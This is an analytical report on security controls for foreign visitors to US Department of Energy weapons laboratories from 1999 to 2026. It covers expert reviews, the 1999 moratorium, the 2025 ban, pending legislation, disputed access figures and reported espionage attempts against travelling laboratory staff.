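The public espionage cases cannot show how much spying by visitors went unnoticed, so in 1999 any decision about the visitor program had to rest partly on judgment. Four groups of experts gave their judgments between June and the end of the year. All four wanted foreign scientists to keep coming to the weapons laboratories, but they disagreed about how dangerous the visits were and, above all, about whether DOE could control them.

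### Who the experts were and what they saw

Two of the reviews began with official requests in March 1999. President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advise presidents on intelligence, for a review that became *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999). Energy Secretary Richardson asked the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, his department's outside advisers, to look at the visitor program in particular, which led to *Working Group on Foreign Visits and Assignments* (1999).

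The other two came from scientists. *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999) presented the views of the Los Alamos Fellows, senior researchers whom the laboratory has honored for their technical work. *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) is by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, engineering and medicine.

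| Reviewers | Members | Access to secrets | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, June | Former senator Warren Rudman (chairman), a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, a Stanford physicist and a former chairman of Goldman Sachs | Read classified files and wrote a secret appendix | 90 days; over 100 interviews and 700 documents; visits to five weapons sites |
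| Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's working group, June | Seven, including a retired Ford executive (chairman), a retired admiral and an engineering dean | None claimed | Three public meetings; visits to three laboratories, of which only Livermore designs weapons |
| Wilhelmy, for the Los Alamos Fellows, June | 72 Fellows on the staff, 14 of them born abroad | Insiders, but they claimed no review of secret files | Argument from experience, staffing figures and examples |
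| National Academies, late 1999 | A committee whose members had worked on related studies | No collective access to the classified assessments | A two-day symposium in August; unclassified reports |

Rudman's Board had by far the best evidence, but Clinton had asked it about DOE's management, and it had no authority to decide whether particular acts of espionage had occurred. The working group heard from DOE's counterintelligence office, and six groups of researchers who use DOE's facilities told it what foreigners contribute. The reviews were only partly independent of each other and of earlier work. The Academies took their figure for the share of unclassified research from the working group, and the Board drew much of its account of the visitor program from GAO's audits.

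### How much danger they saw in visitors

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's working group concluded that visitors were not a high security risk. It relied on its statement that there was "no known instance" of a visitor spying, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Fellows reached a similar conclusion by considering how a secret could get out. Foreigners at Los Alamos worked only in the open part of the laboratory. According to Wilhelmy, classified information could reach them only if the physical barriers failed or a cleared employee deliberately revealed it, so the most likely culprit was an American with a clearance.

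That argument leaves out elicitation. An employee who corrects a guest's half-right remark can reveal information without consciously deciding to. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board considered elicitation a strength of Chinese intelligence and wrote that it had worked very well against unprepared DOE staff. The Board observed that foreign agents probably could not shoot their way into a weapons laboratory, but they could apply for a pass, walk in and start a conversation.

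The Board gave no public example, and elsewhere it was more careful. It wrote that the evidence, classified and unclassified, was not conclusive, and that hard evidence pointed to only sporadic penetrations of the laboratories by foreign intelligence services. It also thought the W88 information could well have come from outside the weapons laboratories.

Even so, the Board's opinion of the visitor program deserves the most weight of the four. Its members had read the secret files and were harsher about DOE than the other reviewers, yet they recommended that the program continue and called some foreign scientists' contributions nearly irreplaceable. They would hardly have done so if the files had shown visitors regularly taking weapons secrets. They may still have seen individual cases, because the secret appendix describes recent instances of "actual and alleged foreign espionage" at the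 laboratories. It is unclear from the public text whether visitors were involved. The Board advised treating visitors with great courtesy and assuming that they might be collecting information for their governments.

### The warning about looking in the wrong place

The National Academies committee warned that a response focused on foreigners would at best misdirect effort and at worst do great damage to research while the real spy stayed in place. The committee knew of no study that had traced a loss of secrets to scientific exchange. It could connect only one foreign national employed at a weapons laboratory, Klaus Fuchs, with espionage. The most notorious recent American spies, such as Aldrich Ames of the CIA, were native-born citizens.

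The committee's own figures also support the warning. In 1998 the weapons laboratories received about 1,824 visitors from sensitive countries, while their employees made 1,814 official trips to such countries. Banning the visitors would not have stopped the trips, and Peter Lee gave away secrets while in China. The warning also mattered because the laboratories had so few counterintelligence officers that any time they spent on visitors left less for employees.

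But the committee went too far when it inferred from the "apparent absence" of significant recent losses that existing procedures for visits and foreign travel had been generally adequate. It had not seen the classified assessments, and GAO had shown that two of the three laboratories rarely ran the background checks. The Ames case, which shows that insiders are dangerous, does not establish that visitors are safe. The two risks can also be connected, since a visitor may find an insider to recruit.

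### Controls that match the risk at each location

The central principle of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's working group was that the controls in a building should depend on what someone could learn or take there, not on whether classified work went on elsewhere at the site. Only 10 to 15 percent of DOE's research was classified, and even at the weapons laboratories the share was about 25 to 30 percent. Guarding a whole site as if all its work were secret would burden the unclassified research, which made up 70 percent or more of the total, and draw attention away from the places where a loss would do the most harm.

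Livermore already had five zones with increasing levels of security. Under the rules the group described, foreigners from sensitive countries could not enter the zones where classified work was done, even with an escort. When anyone without a clearance entered one of these zones, all classified work there had to stop, even behind closed office doors, until that person left.

The group then worked out what the principle meant for different laboratories and visitors:

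- Lawrence Berkeley, which did no classified research, should not have to wait for background checks on short-term visitors from sensitive countries.
- Argonne, Oak Ridge and Brookhaven, which did a little, should have their own set of rules.
- Assignees from sensitive countries should pass a check before arriving at any laboratory, including those with no classified work. So should assignees from any other country who would enter sensitive areas.

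Berkeley had no classified research to steal, so the rule for assignees does not follow from location. The group made this exception because assignees have far more contact with staff and equipment than a guest who comes for an afternoon. It was right to do so, since elicitation and recruitment depend on relationships. The exception also shows a limit of protecting secrets by location, because people who work in a restricted area still know its secrets when they go home.

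The National Academies committee supported the same approach, which it called building "high fences around narrow areas". It compared the laboratories to microelectronics companies, whose researchers take part in open science on materials while the companies keep the design and manufacture of a particular device secret. To protect what employees know, the committee recommended training. It said managers should define what staff could discuss with foreign experts and make sure everyone understood the limits.

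The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also wanted a clear line between secure and open areas. The working group had described how these zones were supposed to work under the rules, but the Board had heard how they failed in practice. Officials told it about an unsecured safe containing restricted data in a part of one weapons laboratory that foreigners frequented. Guards had not checked the safe since August 1998.

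### The dispute over lists of sensitive technologies

Zones are less useful for information that is unclassified but still valuable, because much of it is in the open buildings. DOE's Office of Counterintelligence had asked every laboratory director for a list of the "sensitive technologies or subjects" under study. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's working group saw no need for new lists, because the export regulations of the Energy, Commerce and State Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already contained lists that companies and government offices knew how to use. The group argued that DOE should classify any project with serious security implications that those rules did not cover. It said that an extra category without a clear definition would confuse people, and that managers would enforce it unevenly.

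The Fellows described the uncertainty inside a laboratory. Recent proposals defined "sensitive" so broadly that almost any research could qualify. For example, Wilhelmy argues that if DOE declared all plutonium research sensitive, the United States would lose the international exchanges that had lent scientific credibility to its nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. Some foreign staff had already decided it was better to do nothing than to work on a subject that might turn out to be sensitive.

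The Fellows also thought that losing unclassified technology usually did little harm. A foreign researcher had played a key part in inventing the laboratory's method of making high-temperature superconducting wire, and without that person the laboratory would probably have had no method to lose. They conceded that disclosing some restricted but unclassified information could damage national security.

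The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also wanted precise guidance, to clear up the confusion among overlapping labels for unclassified nuclear information. A DOE task force had found in 1996 that the department's definitions of sensitive topics were not specific enough to be useful. The task force told the intelligence office to develop a better method but set no deadline, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had done the work. The remaining question was whether DOE needed a category between public and secret that went beyond the export rules.

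The working group's answer was clear, but its alternative, relying on classification and export rules, was imprecise. Classifying a project generally shuts out foreign colleagues and open publication, so managers will hesitate to do it for a technology that is only promising. Export rules cover only what officials have already written into them. DOE officials had also told GAO that the harm depends on what the visitor's country does not yet know, which export rules cannot take into account. DOE's 2026 order is a compromise that relies mostly on existing categories but includes a risk matrix, the kind of additional list that the working group opposed.

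### Could DOE run such a system?

Graded controls require administrators to know what work goes on in each building, distinguish assignees from short-term visitors, and notice when a visitor's project changes. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's working group thought DOE's policies were sound but difficult to apply consistently. It believed Richardson's new management structure was well suited to doing so. It also supported his plan to let laboratory directors approve visits and to hold them accountable for their decisions.

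The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that DOE was incapable of lasting reform on its own, even under an energetic secretary. DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. Authority was so scattered that officials usually replied "It depends" when Board members asked whom they reported to, and Sandia had answered to nine different DOE security organizations.

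DOE's own audits found that it took 35 months to write a work order to replace a lock at a building with sensitive nuclear information, and 45 months to fix a doorknob that stuck open and let people into sensitive areas. Clinton signed his directive on DOE counterintelligence on 11 February 1998, but the laboratories did not receive the plan to implement it until 4 March 1999.

The Board therefore wanted more outside control over visits than the working group did. Employees proposing to host someone from a sensitive country would have to justify the visit, and an independent office would audit how the laboratories monitored such visits. The two reviews also disagreed about DOE's new Field Management Council. The working group wanted the council to approve the rules for laboratories with limited classified work. The Board complained that DOE's new security chief needed the council's approval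 for his policies, although he had no seat on it and most of its members were the managers his policies would affect.

To support its charge, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board published an appendix of warnings and events that begins in 1976. Besides GAO's audits, the warnings about foreign visitors include these:

- In 1985 the director of central intelligence raised concerns with the energy secretary, and a draft DOE paper admitted a "problem with foreign visitors".
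- In 1986 an internal DOE team found that headquarters had very little data on the foreigners at its sites.
- In 1994 the FBI recalled the agents it had lent to DOE, after what it called "futile attempts" to manage the issue of foreign visitors better.
- In 1996 Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis ordered new measures on visitors and counterintelligence. Officials ignored most of them after he left the next year.
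- In April 1997 the FBI's director personally delivered a critical report to the energy secretary. By July he and the director of central intelligence were concerned that DOE had not acted on it.

The appendix makes the warnings look more numerous than they were. Its list of reports on foreign visitors has ten entries, but three are overlapping GAO publications, and two are inspector general statements summarized in identical words. Two others have classified findings, and one is about foreign-owned contractors.

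By contrast, the entry for December 1990 reports that a DOE task force had concluded that security would suffer little if the department stopped running records checks on visitors. The Board blamed DOE for letting this task force's reforms lapse, but DOE's decision in 1994 to exempt Los Alamos and Sandia from most checks was consistent with the task force's view. DOE had received conflicting advice about visitors and could not have followed all of it.

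The evidence still supports the Board's main charge, since auditors had found the same faults repeatedly before 1999 and found some of them again in 2002. Less evidence supports the Board's remedy, which was to put the weapons laboratories under a new agency, either semi-autonomous within DOE or fully independent. Congress chose the semi-autonomous version when it created the NNSA in October 1999.

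The Board had described the previous 20 years as a controlled experiment "of a sort", in which the space agency NASA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had combined good science with respectable security. But those agencies differ from DOE in many ways besides how they are organized, and neither runs nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2008, when the NNSA was in charge, auditors still found poor visitor records at one weapons laboratory.

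### What the reviewers had at stake

Laboratory scientists gain from openness, and the Fellows needed foreign recruits. Wilhelmy describes a postdoctoral opening in nuclear materials that drew 24 applicants, none of them American. In February 1999 all five top candidates for the laboratory's most coveted fellowships were foreign. Three declined, and the top two told their sponsors that they did so because of the situation at Los Alamos. These losses were real, but the Fellows chose the examples, and losing a good postdoc would affect them more directly than losing a secret.

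People who review security have the opposite incentive. They can expect blame for a spy they missed, but not for a chemist who took a job elsewhere. Three of the Board's four members had experience in intelligence or intelligence oversight, and the Board borrowed staff from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department. Its physicist, Sidney Drell, had also long advised the government and the intelligence agencies.

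The most credible statements are therefore those that went against their authors' interests. The Board defended the visitor program. The Fellows admitted that contact between foreigners and cleared colleagues was a risk that needed constant vigilance. The working group advised a department that wanted visits to continue, but it still asked for background checks on long-term guests, even where nothing was classified. Together, these concessions make a reasonable case for keeping the program, checking the people who stay longest and training the employees who deal with them.

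The experts also considered what the country gained from the visits, a question that audits and prosecutions had left out. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's working group estimated that DOE's laboratories did only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development, so they depended heavily on work done elsewhere. It described how a Russian scientist, Natalia Zaitseva, had helped Livermore grow crystals for the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser used in weapons research. A crystal that had taken two years to grow now took about six weeks.

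But none of the four reviews weighed such gains against losses on a common scale, because nobody knew the losses. Even the number of visitors was uncertain. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported 7,600 foreign scientists at the weapons laboratories in 1998, about 34 percent of them from sensitive countries. The National Academies committee counted 6,398 for the same year, about 29 percent of them from sensitive countries. The totals differ by about 1,200 visitors, possibly because they rest on different definitions.

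## Restrictions from 1999 to 2026 and their effects

The experts who reported in 1999 wanted foreign scientists to keep visiting the weapons laboratories, but under better control. That October, Congress halted most visits from sensitive countries until security officials vouched for the laboratories' security. That halt was temporary, but since April 2025 a lasting ban has kept most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the nuclear weapons complex. Some members of Congress want a similar ban at all 17 national laboratories. There are only partial figures for the losses these measures caused, and none for how much espionage they prevented.

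### The 1999 moratorium

The 1999 law, codified in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*, had a permanent rule and a temporary one. The permanent rule required a background review before any citizen or agent of a sensitive country entered a non-public area of Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia. Congress said the agencies should finish each review within 15 days but did not make the deadline binding.

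The temporary rule was a moratorium on admitting these visitors. It began on 4 November 1999 and had to last until 3 January 2000 or until 45 days after the energy secretary sent Congress certifications from three officials, whichever was later. DOE's director of counterintelligence, the director of the FBI and the director of central intelligence each had to certify that a laboratory's visitor program followed DOE's orders and presidential directives, protected against accidental disclosure, and posed no "undue risk" to national security.

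The FBI or CIA director could keep the moratorium in place by refusing to sign, which gave the two agencies much more power over the program than they had when they only searched their files for DOE.

The energy secretary could waive the moratorium for a particular person or delegation if the visit served national security. He could delegate this power only to his counterintelligence director. By the seventh day of each month, he had to send four congressional committees a classified report justifying each waiver from the previous month and noting any adverse information from a background review.

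The moratorium exempted foreigners who were already working at the laboratories on 5 October 1999 and had undergone a review. It also exempted two programs: cooperative threat reduction, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons, and DOE's work on protecting and accounting for nuclear materials. These exemptions kept existing projects going, but they did not match the risks very well. The moratorium blocked newcomers on two-day visits but allowed researchers with years at Livermore, who had more chances to draw out a secret.

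Congress also created the NNSA that October, adding a layer of management over the weapons laboratories. The current access law therefore assigns duties to both the energy secretary and the NNSA's administrator.

### Rules on subjects and foreign sponsors

In August 2018 Congress ordered a two-year trial of DOE doing its own background reviews in addition to those by the FBI and the director of national intelligence. DOE had to report afterward how the two kinds compared in speed and effectiveness. The trial was sensible because slow answers from other agencies had been a problem since GAO's first audit. But background reviews look for a bad record, and DOE had argued in 1997 that the people who collect information for foreign governments increasingly didn't have one.

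DOE's risk matrix, also from 2018, addresses this weakness by taking into account what a visitor could learn. Jay Tilden, who directs DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, says in *Testimony of Jay Tilden* (2025) that the matrix sorts the risks in emerging fields such as artificial intelligence and quantum information science, and guides the controls on foreign involvement in them. A visitor with a clean record can therefore still face extra review. But the matrix depends on someone describing the work accurately, and hosts had often failed to do so in the audits.

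Other rules apply to people who already have access. Since 2019 DOE has barred its employees and laboratory contractors from foreign governments' talent recruitment programs, first under Order 486.1 and then under Order 486.1A. Congress defined "malign" talent recruitment programs in 2022. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) summarizes the definition as programs that are backed by a country of concern and offer compensation for something improper, such as transferring intellectual property without permission.

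These rules fit the laboratories' espionage cases better than visitor controls do, because most of those cases involved people with authorized access. But the rules rely on honest disclosure, and Lookman's false statement at Los Alamos showed that this is a weakness.

### The ban in force since April 2025

The present ban began as Section 3112 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) repealed that provision and moved its contents to title 10 of the U.S. Code as section 6222, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*.

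Section 6222 still requires a background review for citizens and agents of any sensitive country. Since 15 April 2025, it has also banned citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from non-public areas that directly support the NNSA's work at the three weapons laboratories, at the plants that produce nuclear weapons, and at sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. The ban does not cover buildings at Livermore that are not used for NNSA work. Ambrose (2024), in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*, reported that Congress's explanatory statement lets officials partition mixed-use buildings, such as the National Ignition Facility, which serves both weapons research and basic science.

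The energy secretary, acting through the NNSA's administrator, can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before the person enters:

- The visit is in the national security interests of the United States.
- The visitor will not learn classified or restricted data.
- DOE or the NNSA has consulted other relevant agencies about reducing the risks.
- The background review found no previously unreported tie to a military or intelligence organization of one of the four countries.

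The last condition rules out visitors only for ties they had not reported, so a Russian physicist who lists a past job at a military institute could still qualify.

The section also lets DOE admit certain people without a waiver, including permanent residents of the United States, people involved in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and people taking part in exchanges on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or other binding agreement. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the restrictions also applied to IAEA inspectors from the four countries, but nothing in the section limits the authority to admit someone involved in an IAEA inspection, although DOE is not obliged to admit any particular inspector.

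In June 2024 the Biden White House opposed a House version of the ban on Chinese and Russian visitors because it would "severely limit" contact with those countries' experts on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too* (2024). The final law's exemption for treaty exchanges partly addresses this objection by letting such contacts continue without a waiver if a binding agreement covers them. An informal arrangement between two laboratories, which is how many scientific contacts start, would not qualify.

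### How many Chinese nationals have access

Supporters of a wider ban cite several figures for Chinese access to the laboratories. The figures run from about 1,300 to 28,028 because they cover different periods and count different things:

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to August 2024 | 28,028 | Chinese nationals who visited DOE laboratories; possibly visits rather than people |
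| Fiscal 2023 | More than 8,000 | Citizens of China and Russia with access to laboratory premises, information or technology, among about 40,000 foreigners |
| Fiscal 2024 | About 3,200 | Chinese nationals approved for access, without permanent residents |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,900 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 2,100 | Chinese nationals in formal employment |
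| Fiscal 2025 | More than 5,000 | Occasions on which Chinese nationals used research facilities, in person or remotely |

The first two rows come from the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026), which took the first from Senator Joni Ernst's office via the New York Post and the second from the Senate Intelligence Committee. It also described the total of the first figure and those for Russia and Iran as "nearly 30,000 trips". If these figures count trips, a scientist who came six times would count six times.

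In January 2026, a group of senators cited the fiscal 2024 figure in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* said the 3,200 had received "clearance", but the letter was about approval to use laboratory sites and projects, which is not a security clearance. It added that the real number was probably far higher because the count left out permanent residents. That omission makes the figure more useful for the current debate, because the proposed ban would also exempt permanent residents.

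The fiscal 2025 figures come from DOE, in a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Sen. Mike Lee (2026). They cannot be added up to give a number of people, because an employee could also use a research facility, and one person could use it twenty times. The first two figures add up to 3,200, the same as the figure for the year before. If both years' figures cover visits and assignments, Chinese access hardly changed in the year the ban began. But the match could be a coincidence. The ban was also in force for less than half of that fiscal year, and it does not cover most of the 17 laboratories.

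### The proposal to cover all 17 laboratories

Senator Marco Rubio had tried to apply the 2024 ban to every DOE laboratory, but Congress did not adopt his version. In March 2025 Senator Tom Cotton revived the idea in the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), known as the GATE Act. The bill goes further than the present law in where it applies and whom it covers, but its test for a waiver is looser:

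| | 1999 moratorium | Ban since April 2025 | Proposed GATE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | All sensitive countries | China, Russia, North Korea, Iran | The same four and Cuba |
| Places | Non-public areas of the weapons laboratories | Non-public areas that directly support the NNSA | All 17 laboratories, including remote access |
| Permanent residents | Covered, if citizens of a listed country | Exempt | Exempt |
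| Test for a waiver | National security interest | Four conditions | Benefits outweigh security and economic risks |
| Notice to Congress | The month after the waiver | At least 30 days before entry | Within 30 days after the waiver |

The GATE Act would also cancel approvals that laboratories had already given. An affected researcher midway through a two-year project would lose access on the day the bill became law, unless the energy secretary certified a waiver after consulting DOE's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official. If the laboratories requested a waiver for each of the 3,200 visits and assignments of fiscal 2025, the secretary would have to decide about 13 requests every working day. Laboratories would probably give up on most waivers. The bill has no exemption for nuclear inspectors or treaty exchanges, so The Washington Times' mistaken description of current law is closer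 to this bill.

In January 2026, eleven senators wrote to Wright asking for an outright ban on Chinese citizens. They were particularly worried about the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up AI development that relies on the laboratories. They argued that China's security laws oblige its citizens to help its intelligence services, that Beijing's intimidation of people abroad makes ordinary vetting inadequate, and that DOE could not properly vet so many applicants. In June, Cotton and Lee asked Wright how DOE accounted for the legal obligation, whether it would cap Chinese participation in unclassified research, and what it was doing about lightly supervised remote users.

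Intimidation is a real gap in the present system, because a background check can reveal that someone once worked for an intelligence service, but not that an officer will threaten the person's parents next year. However, nationality is a poor guide to who is vulnerable to such threats. The GATE Act would exclude Chinese citizens but exempt those with American green cards, who have the same obligation under Chinese law. Naturalized Americans can also have relatives in China.

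At a Senate hearing in February 2025, former DOE under secretary for science Paul Dabbar supported extending the ban beyond the weapons laboratories, the technology news site MeriTalk reported. He also complained that DOE's orders left too much to the judgment of officials and laboratory employees. He wanted under secretaries to personally approve hiring, visits and meetings involving high-risk countries. The audits support his complaint, since hosts repeatedly misjudged which subjects were sensitive. But his remedy would move the decision to people who know less about the science and have less time for each case.

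Anna Puglisi of the Hoover Institution suggested a "pre-check" system that would make collaboration easier for researchers who follow clear security standards. Officials would have more time for harder cases, although a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit someone who had already qualified.

DOE argues for managing the risk case by case. Tilden told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that all foreign nationals undergo background checks, that DOE can revoke access when the balance of risk and benefit changes, and that its strategies for foreign access should prevent "blanket prohibitions". He distinguished the weapons laboratories from the Office of Science laboratories, which do fundamental research and host thousands of foreign users, but said both need talent from around the world to compete in AI and other new fields. If DOE does check every foreign visitor, it checks a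 much larger share than in the mid-1990s, when it checked 16 percent of visits from sensitive countries to the weapons laboratories. Tilden speaks for a department that benefits from foreign talent, but he also runs its counterintelligence work and would share the blame for any espionage by a visitor.

Geraldine Richmond, a chemist and former DOE under secretary, raised a different concern at the February hearing, that sudden budget cuts would leave laboratory staff with mortgages to pay and offers from China. Barring foreigners would not reduce this risk, because it involves Americans with valuable knowledge. MeriTalk also reported her as saying that nearly 1,000 employees would lose their jobs to comply with the ban. This is doubtful, because the ban exempts permanent residents and Richmond was talking about budget cuts, which the article may have confused with the ban.

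### Where the bills stand

The Senate version of the GATE Act went to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee in March 2025. Lee, a cosponsor, chairs the committee, but in June 2026 he and Cotton said its Democrats were blocking the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases (2026). Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on 13 August 2026, and the Washington Free Beacon expected it to attract broad bipartisan support. Later that month, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker still showed no cosponsors and no action beyond its introduction (AIP, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026*, 2026).

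A wider ban could also become law through the annual intelligence bill. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a version for fiscal 2027 that would deny national intelligence funding to the laboratories unless they refuse entry to nationals of countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Iran. The more intelligence funding a laboratory receives, the more it would lose by not complying, and a laboratory that receives none could ignore the condition. The committee's summary doesn't mention waivers or an exemption for permanent residents.

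The Senate Intelligence Committee, which Cotton chairs, approved its own intelligence bill 14 to 3 in May, as reported in JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. Congress usually folds the intelligence bill, or parts of it, into the much larger defense authorization bill at the end of the year, according to CyberScoop, and it did so for fiscal 2026. The House condition could therefore pass even if the GATE Act never leaves committee.

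*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the fiscal 2027 defense bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. A Defense Daily headline from later in the autumn shows that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was still discussing what the final version might contain. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

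### Visits after 1999

The public record contains no conviction of anyone in the visitor program for taking secrets from Los Alamos or Livermore, either before 1999 or since. Comparing convictions before and after the restrictions therefore cannot show whether the restrictions deterred any spies.

Visits are easier to count, but the number before the 1999 law is uncertain. GAO recorded 6,998 foreign visitors to the weapons laboratories in 1996. For 1998, the National Academies committee counted 6,398, while the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported 7,600. Depending on which 1998 figure is used, visits had either fallen or risen by about 9 percent before Congress acted. A change of that size after the law could easily come from a different way of counting.

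The moratorium must have stopped some visits. It had to last at least 60 days, and in 1998 the weapons laboratories received about 1,824 visitors from sensitive countries, or roughly 300 every 60 days. Exemptions and waivers would reduce the number of visits stopped, and a delay in certifying the laboratories would increase it. Some of the people who were stopped probably came later.

The long-term figures show no sign that the law shrank the visitor program across DOE. The department estimated 20,000 or more foreign visitors to all its laboratories in 1996, and its inspector general later counted about 18,000 a year for fiscal 2014 to 2016. The Senate Intelligence Committee's figure for fiscal 2023 was about 40,000, but it is not comparable with the others because it includes people who had access only to information or technology. The law's moratorium applied only to the weapons laboratories,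 so a steady total could hide a decline there and growth elsewhere.

The 2025 ban allows a better comparison because it applies to the weapons laboratories but not to the other 14. Suppose Chinese assignments fell by 60 percent at Livermore and by 20 percent at Argonne, a science laboratory. Stricter visa rules or tighter budgets could explain a fall at both places, so the extra 40 percentage points at Livermore would be a better estimate of the ban's effect than the full 60. That estimate could still be too high, because a chemist who can no longer work at Livermore may go to Argonne, which would make the decline there smaller.

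DOE's published totals for fiscal 2025 cannot support this calculation because they do not separate the weapons laboratories from the rest. Tilden told Congress that DOE had granted waivers only as the law allows, but gave no number. A count of waivers, together with monthly figures for each laboratory, would show how many people the ban has kept out, but not how many of them were dangerous.

### Recruitment and the end of the exchange with China

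The Los Alamos Fellows reported that the two top candidates for a prestigious fellowship had turned it down because of the situation at the laboratory. This is the best-known evidence that restrictions hurt recruitment, but the 1999 law cannot have caused the refusals, because the fellowship round took place in February 1999, eight months before Congress acted and a month before Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee. The candidates may have been reacting to the growing publicity about Chinese espionage or to rules they expected. Their decisions show that a laboratory can lose people because of its reputation before any new rule takes effect.

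The following year, Asian American academic groups called for a boycott of the laboratories over Lee's treatment. The call shows how angry they were, but not how many scientists stayed away. Several events had also fallen within a few months of each other: Lee's dismissal and arrest, the Cox Report, DOE's stricter visitor rules of July 1999 and the October law. Any of these could have led someone to decide against Los Alamos in 2000, so anyone counting the scientists who stayed away would also have to separate the effects of each event.

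The exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories on arms control and the protection of nuclear materials also ended after the Cox Report. The moratorium's exemption for nuclear material programs might have covered part of the exchange's work, but it did not cover joint research on verifying arms control treaties. The exemption for threat reduction applied only to former Soviet states.

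The exchange might have ended even if Congress had never written the Cox Report, since Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The program was among the most closely supervised contacts the laboratories had with China, and its purpose was to make nuclear weapons and materials safer. A restriction that ends such a program gives up a known benefit to prevent a leak that nobody has publicly shown.

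### Safeguards against discrimination

The Lee case left a lasting question about whether research security singles out scientists of Chinese descent. In January 2026 GAO examined how DOE and four other agencies guard against this when they review research grants for improper foreign influence. A 2022 law requires them to do so without targeting, stigmatizing or discriminating against anyone because of race, ethnicity or national origin. GAO looked for five safeguards and rated DOE as follows:

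| Safeguard | DOE's progress |
|---|---|
| Several levels of review | Fully adopted |
| Commitment from leaders | Fully adopted |
| Transparent review process | Partly adopted or planned |
| Staff training in nondiscrimination | Partly adopted or planned |
| Collecting demographic data and using it to assess reviews | Not adopted |

None of the five agencies had tested whether its safeguards against discrimination worked, and GAO recommended that all of them do so. DOE disagreed, saying it had designed its process to ensure nondiscrimination. But a process with fair rules can still produce unfair results, so its design does not remove the need for testing. DOE's visitor program also had sound rules on paper in the 1990s, and auditors found problems when they checked what the laboratories did.

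The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, told GAO that 570 of the 657 allegations of improper foreign influence it had recorded by November 2024 involved China. That share (87 percent) does not establish whether reviewers were biased. GAO pointed out that some Chinese programs may target ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, which would expose them to more allegations even if every reviewer were fair. Reviewers who looked harder at Chinese names would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, an agency would need to compare how often it investigates researchers of different backgrounds who have similar foreign ties.

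GAO's findings about DOE concern grants, but the same problem is more acute for access to the laboratories. The 2025 ban depends on citizenship or acting as an agent, and exempts permanent residents. DOE's access order also considers birthplace. Tilden testified that DOE's grant reviews focus on individual behavior. The access rules instead start with nationality and birthplace, and consider behavior afterwards.

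## Counts of collection attempts, returning researchers and joint papers

No public case shows a foreign visitor taking secrets from a weapons laboratory, so people who want stricter access rules often cite counts of espionage attempts that employees reported, scientists who worked at Los Alamos and later returned to China, or papers that DOE-supported researchers wrote with Chinese partners. The first count covers attempts to get information that people were not supposed to have, while the other two mostly measure knowledge and skill that American laboratories shared legally.

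### Laboratory employees abroad

The most detailed count of attempts covers employees on official trips rather than visitors. GAO's *National Security Controls Over Contractors Traveling to Foreign Countries Need Strengthening* (2000) reports over 75 attempts at espionage against travelers from Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge in fiscal years 1995 to 1999. Counterintelligence officers learned of many of them by debriefing the travelers. Because the records were classified, GAO chose the most relevant incidents and worked with DOE on versions it could publish, which leave out the names of the countries.

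Many of the incidents took place in hotels. One traveler found the casing of his computer cracked, apparently because someone had tried to pry it open. Another went to bed after dinner and woke six hours later to beeping from a laptop he had not used on the trip. He concluded that someone had opened it and left the battery to run down. A third called his wife, who mentioned that she would be playing bingo on a bus trip. Soon afterward someone in the hotel lounge brought up the trip, and the next day another person asked him what bingo was.

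Other incidents happened in meetings. During one discussion, a host-country official pounded on a wooden wall panel until it opened, changed the tapes in the recording equipment behind it, and closed it again. Before another meeting, an American delegation privately discussed its negotiating strategy and the issues it wanted to avoid. The host chairman then opened the meeting by listing those issues almost point by point.

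Elicitation was common too, and some of it happened in countries that DOE did not consider sensitive. In one such country, a local man asked a traveler for classified weapons information over dinner. He had pressed other laboratory scientists the same way during the previous three years. At a cryptology conference, a man who said he worked for his country's security agency asked another traveler about codebreaking work they had done years before. Neither traveler gave away any information.

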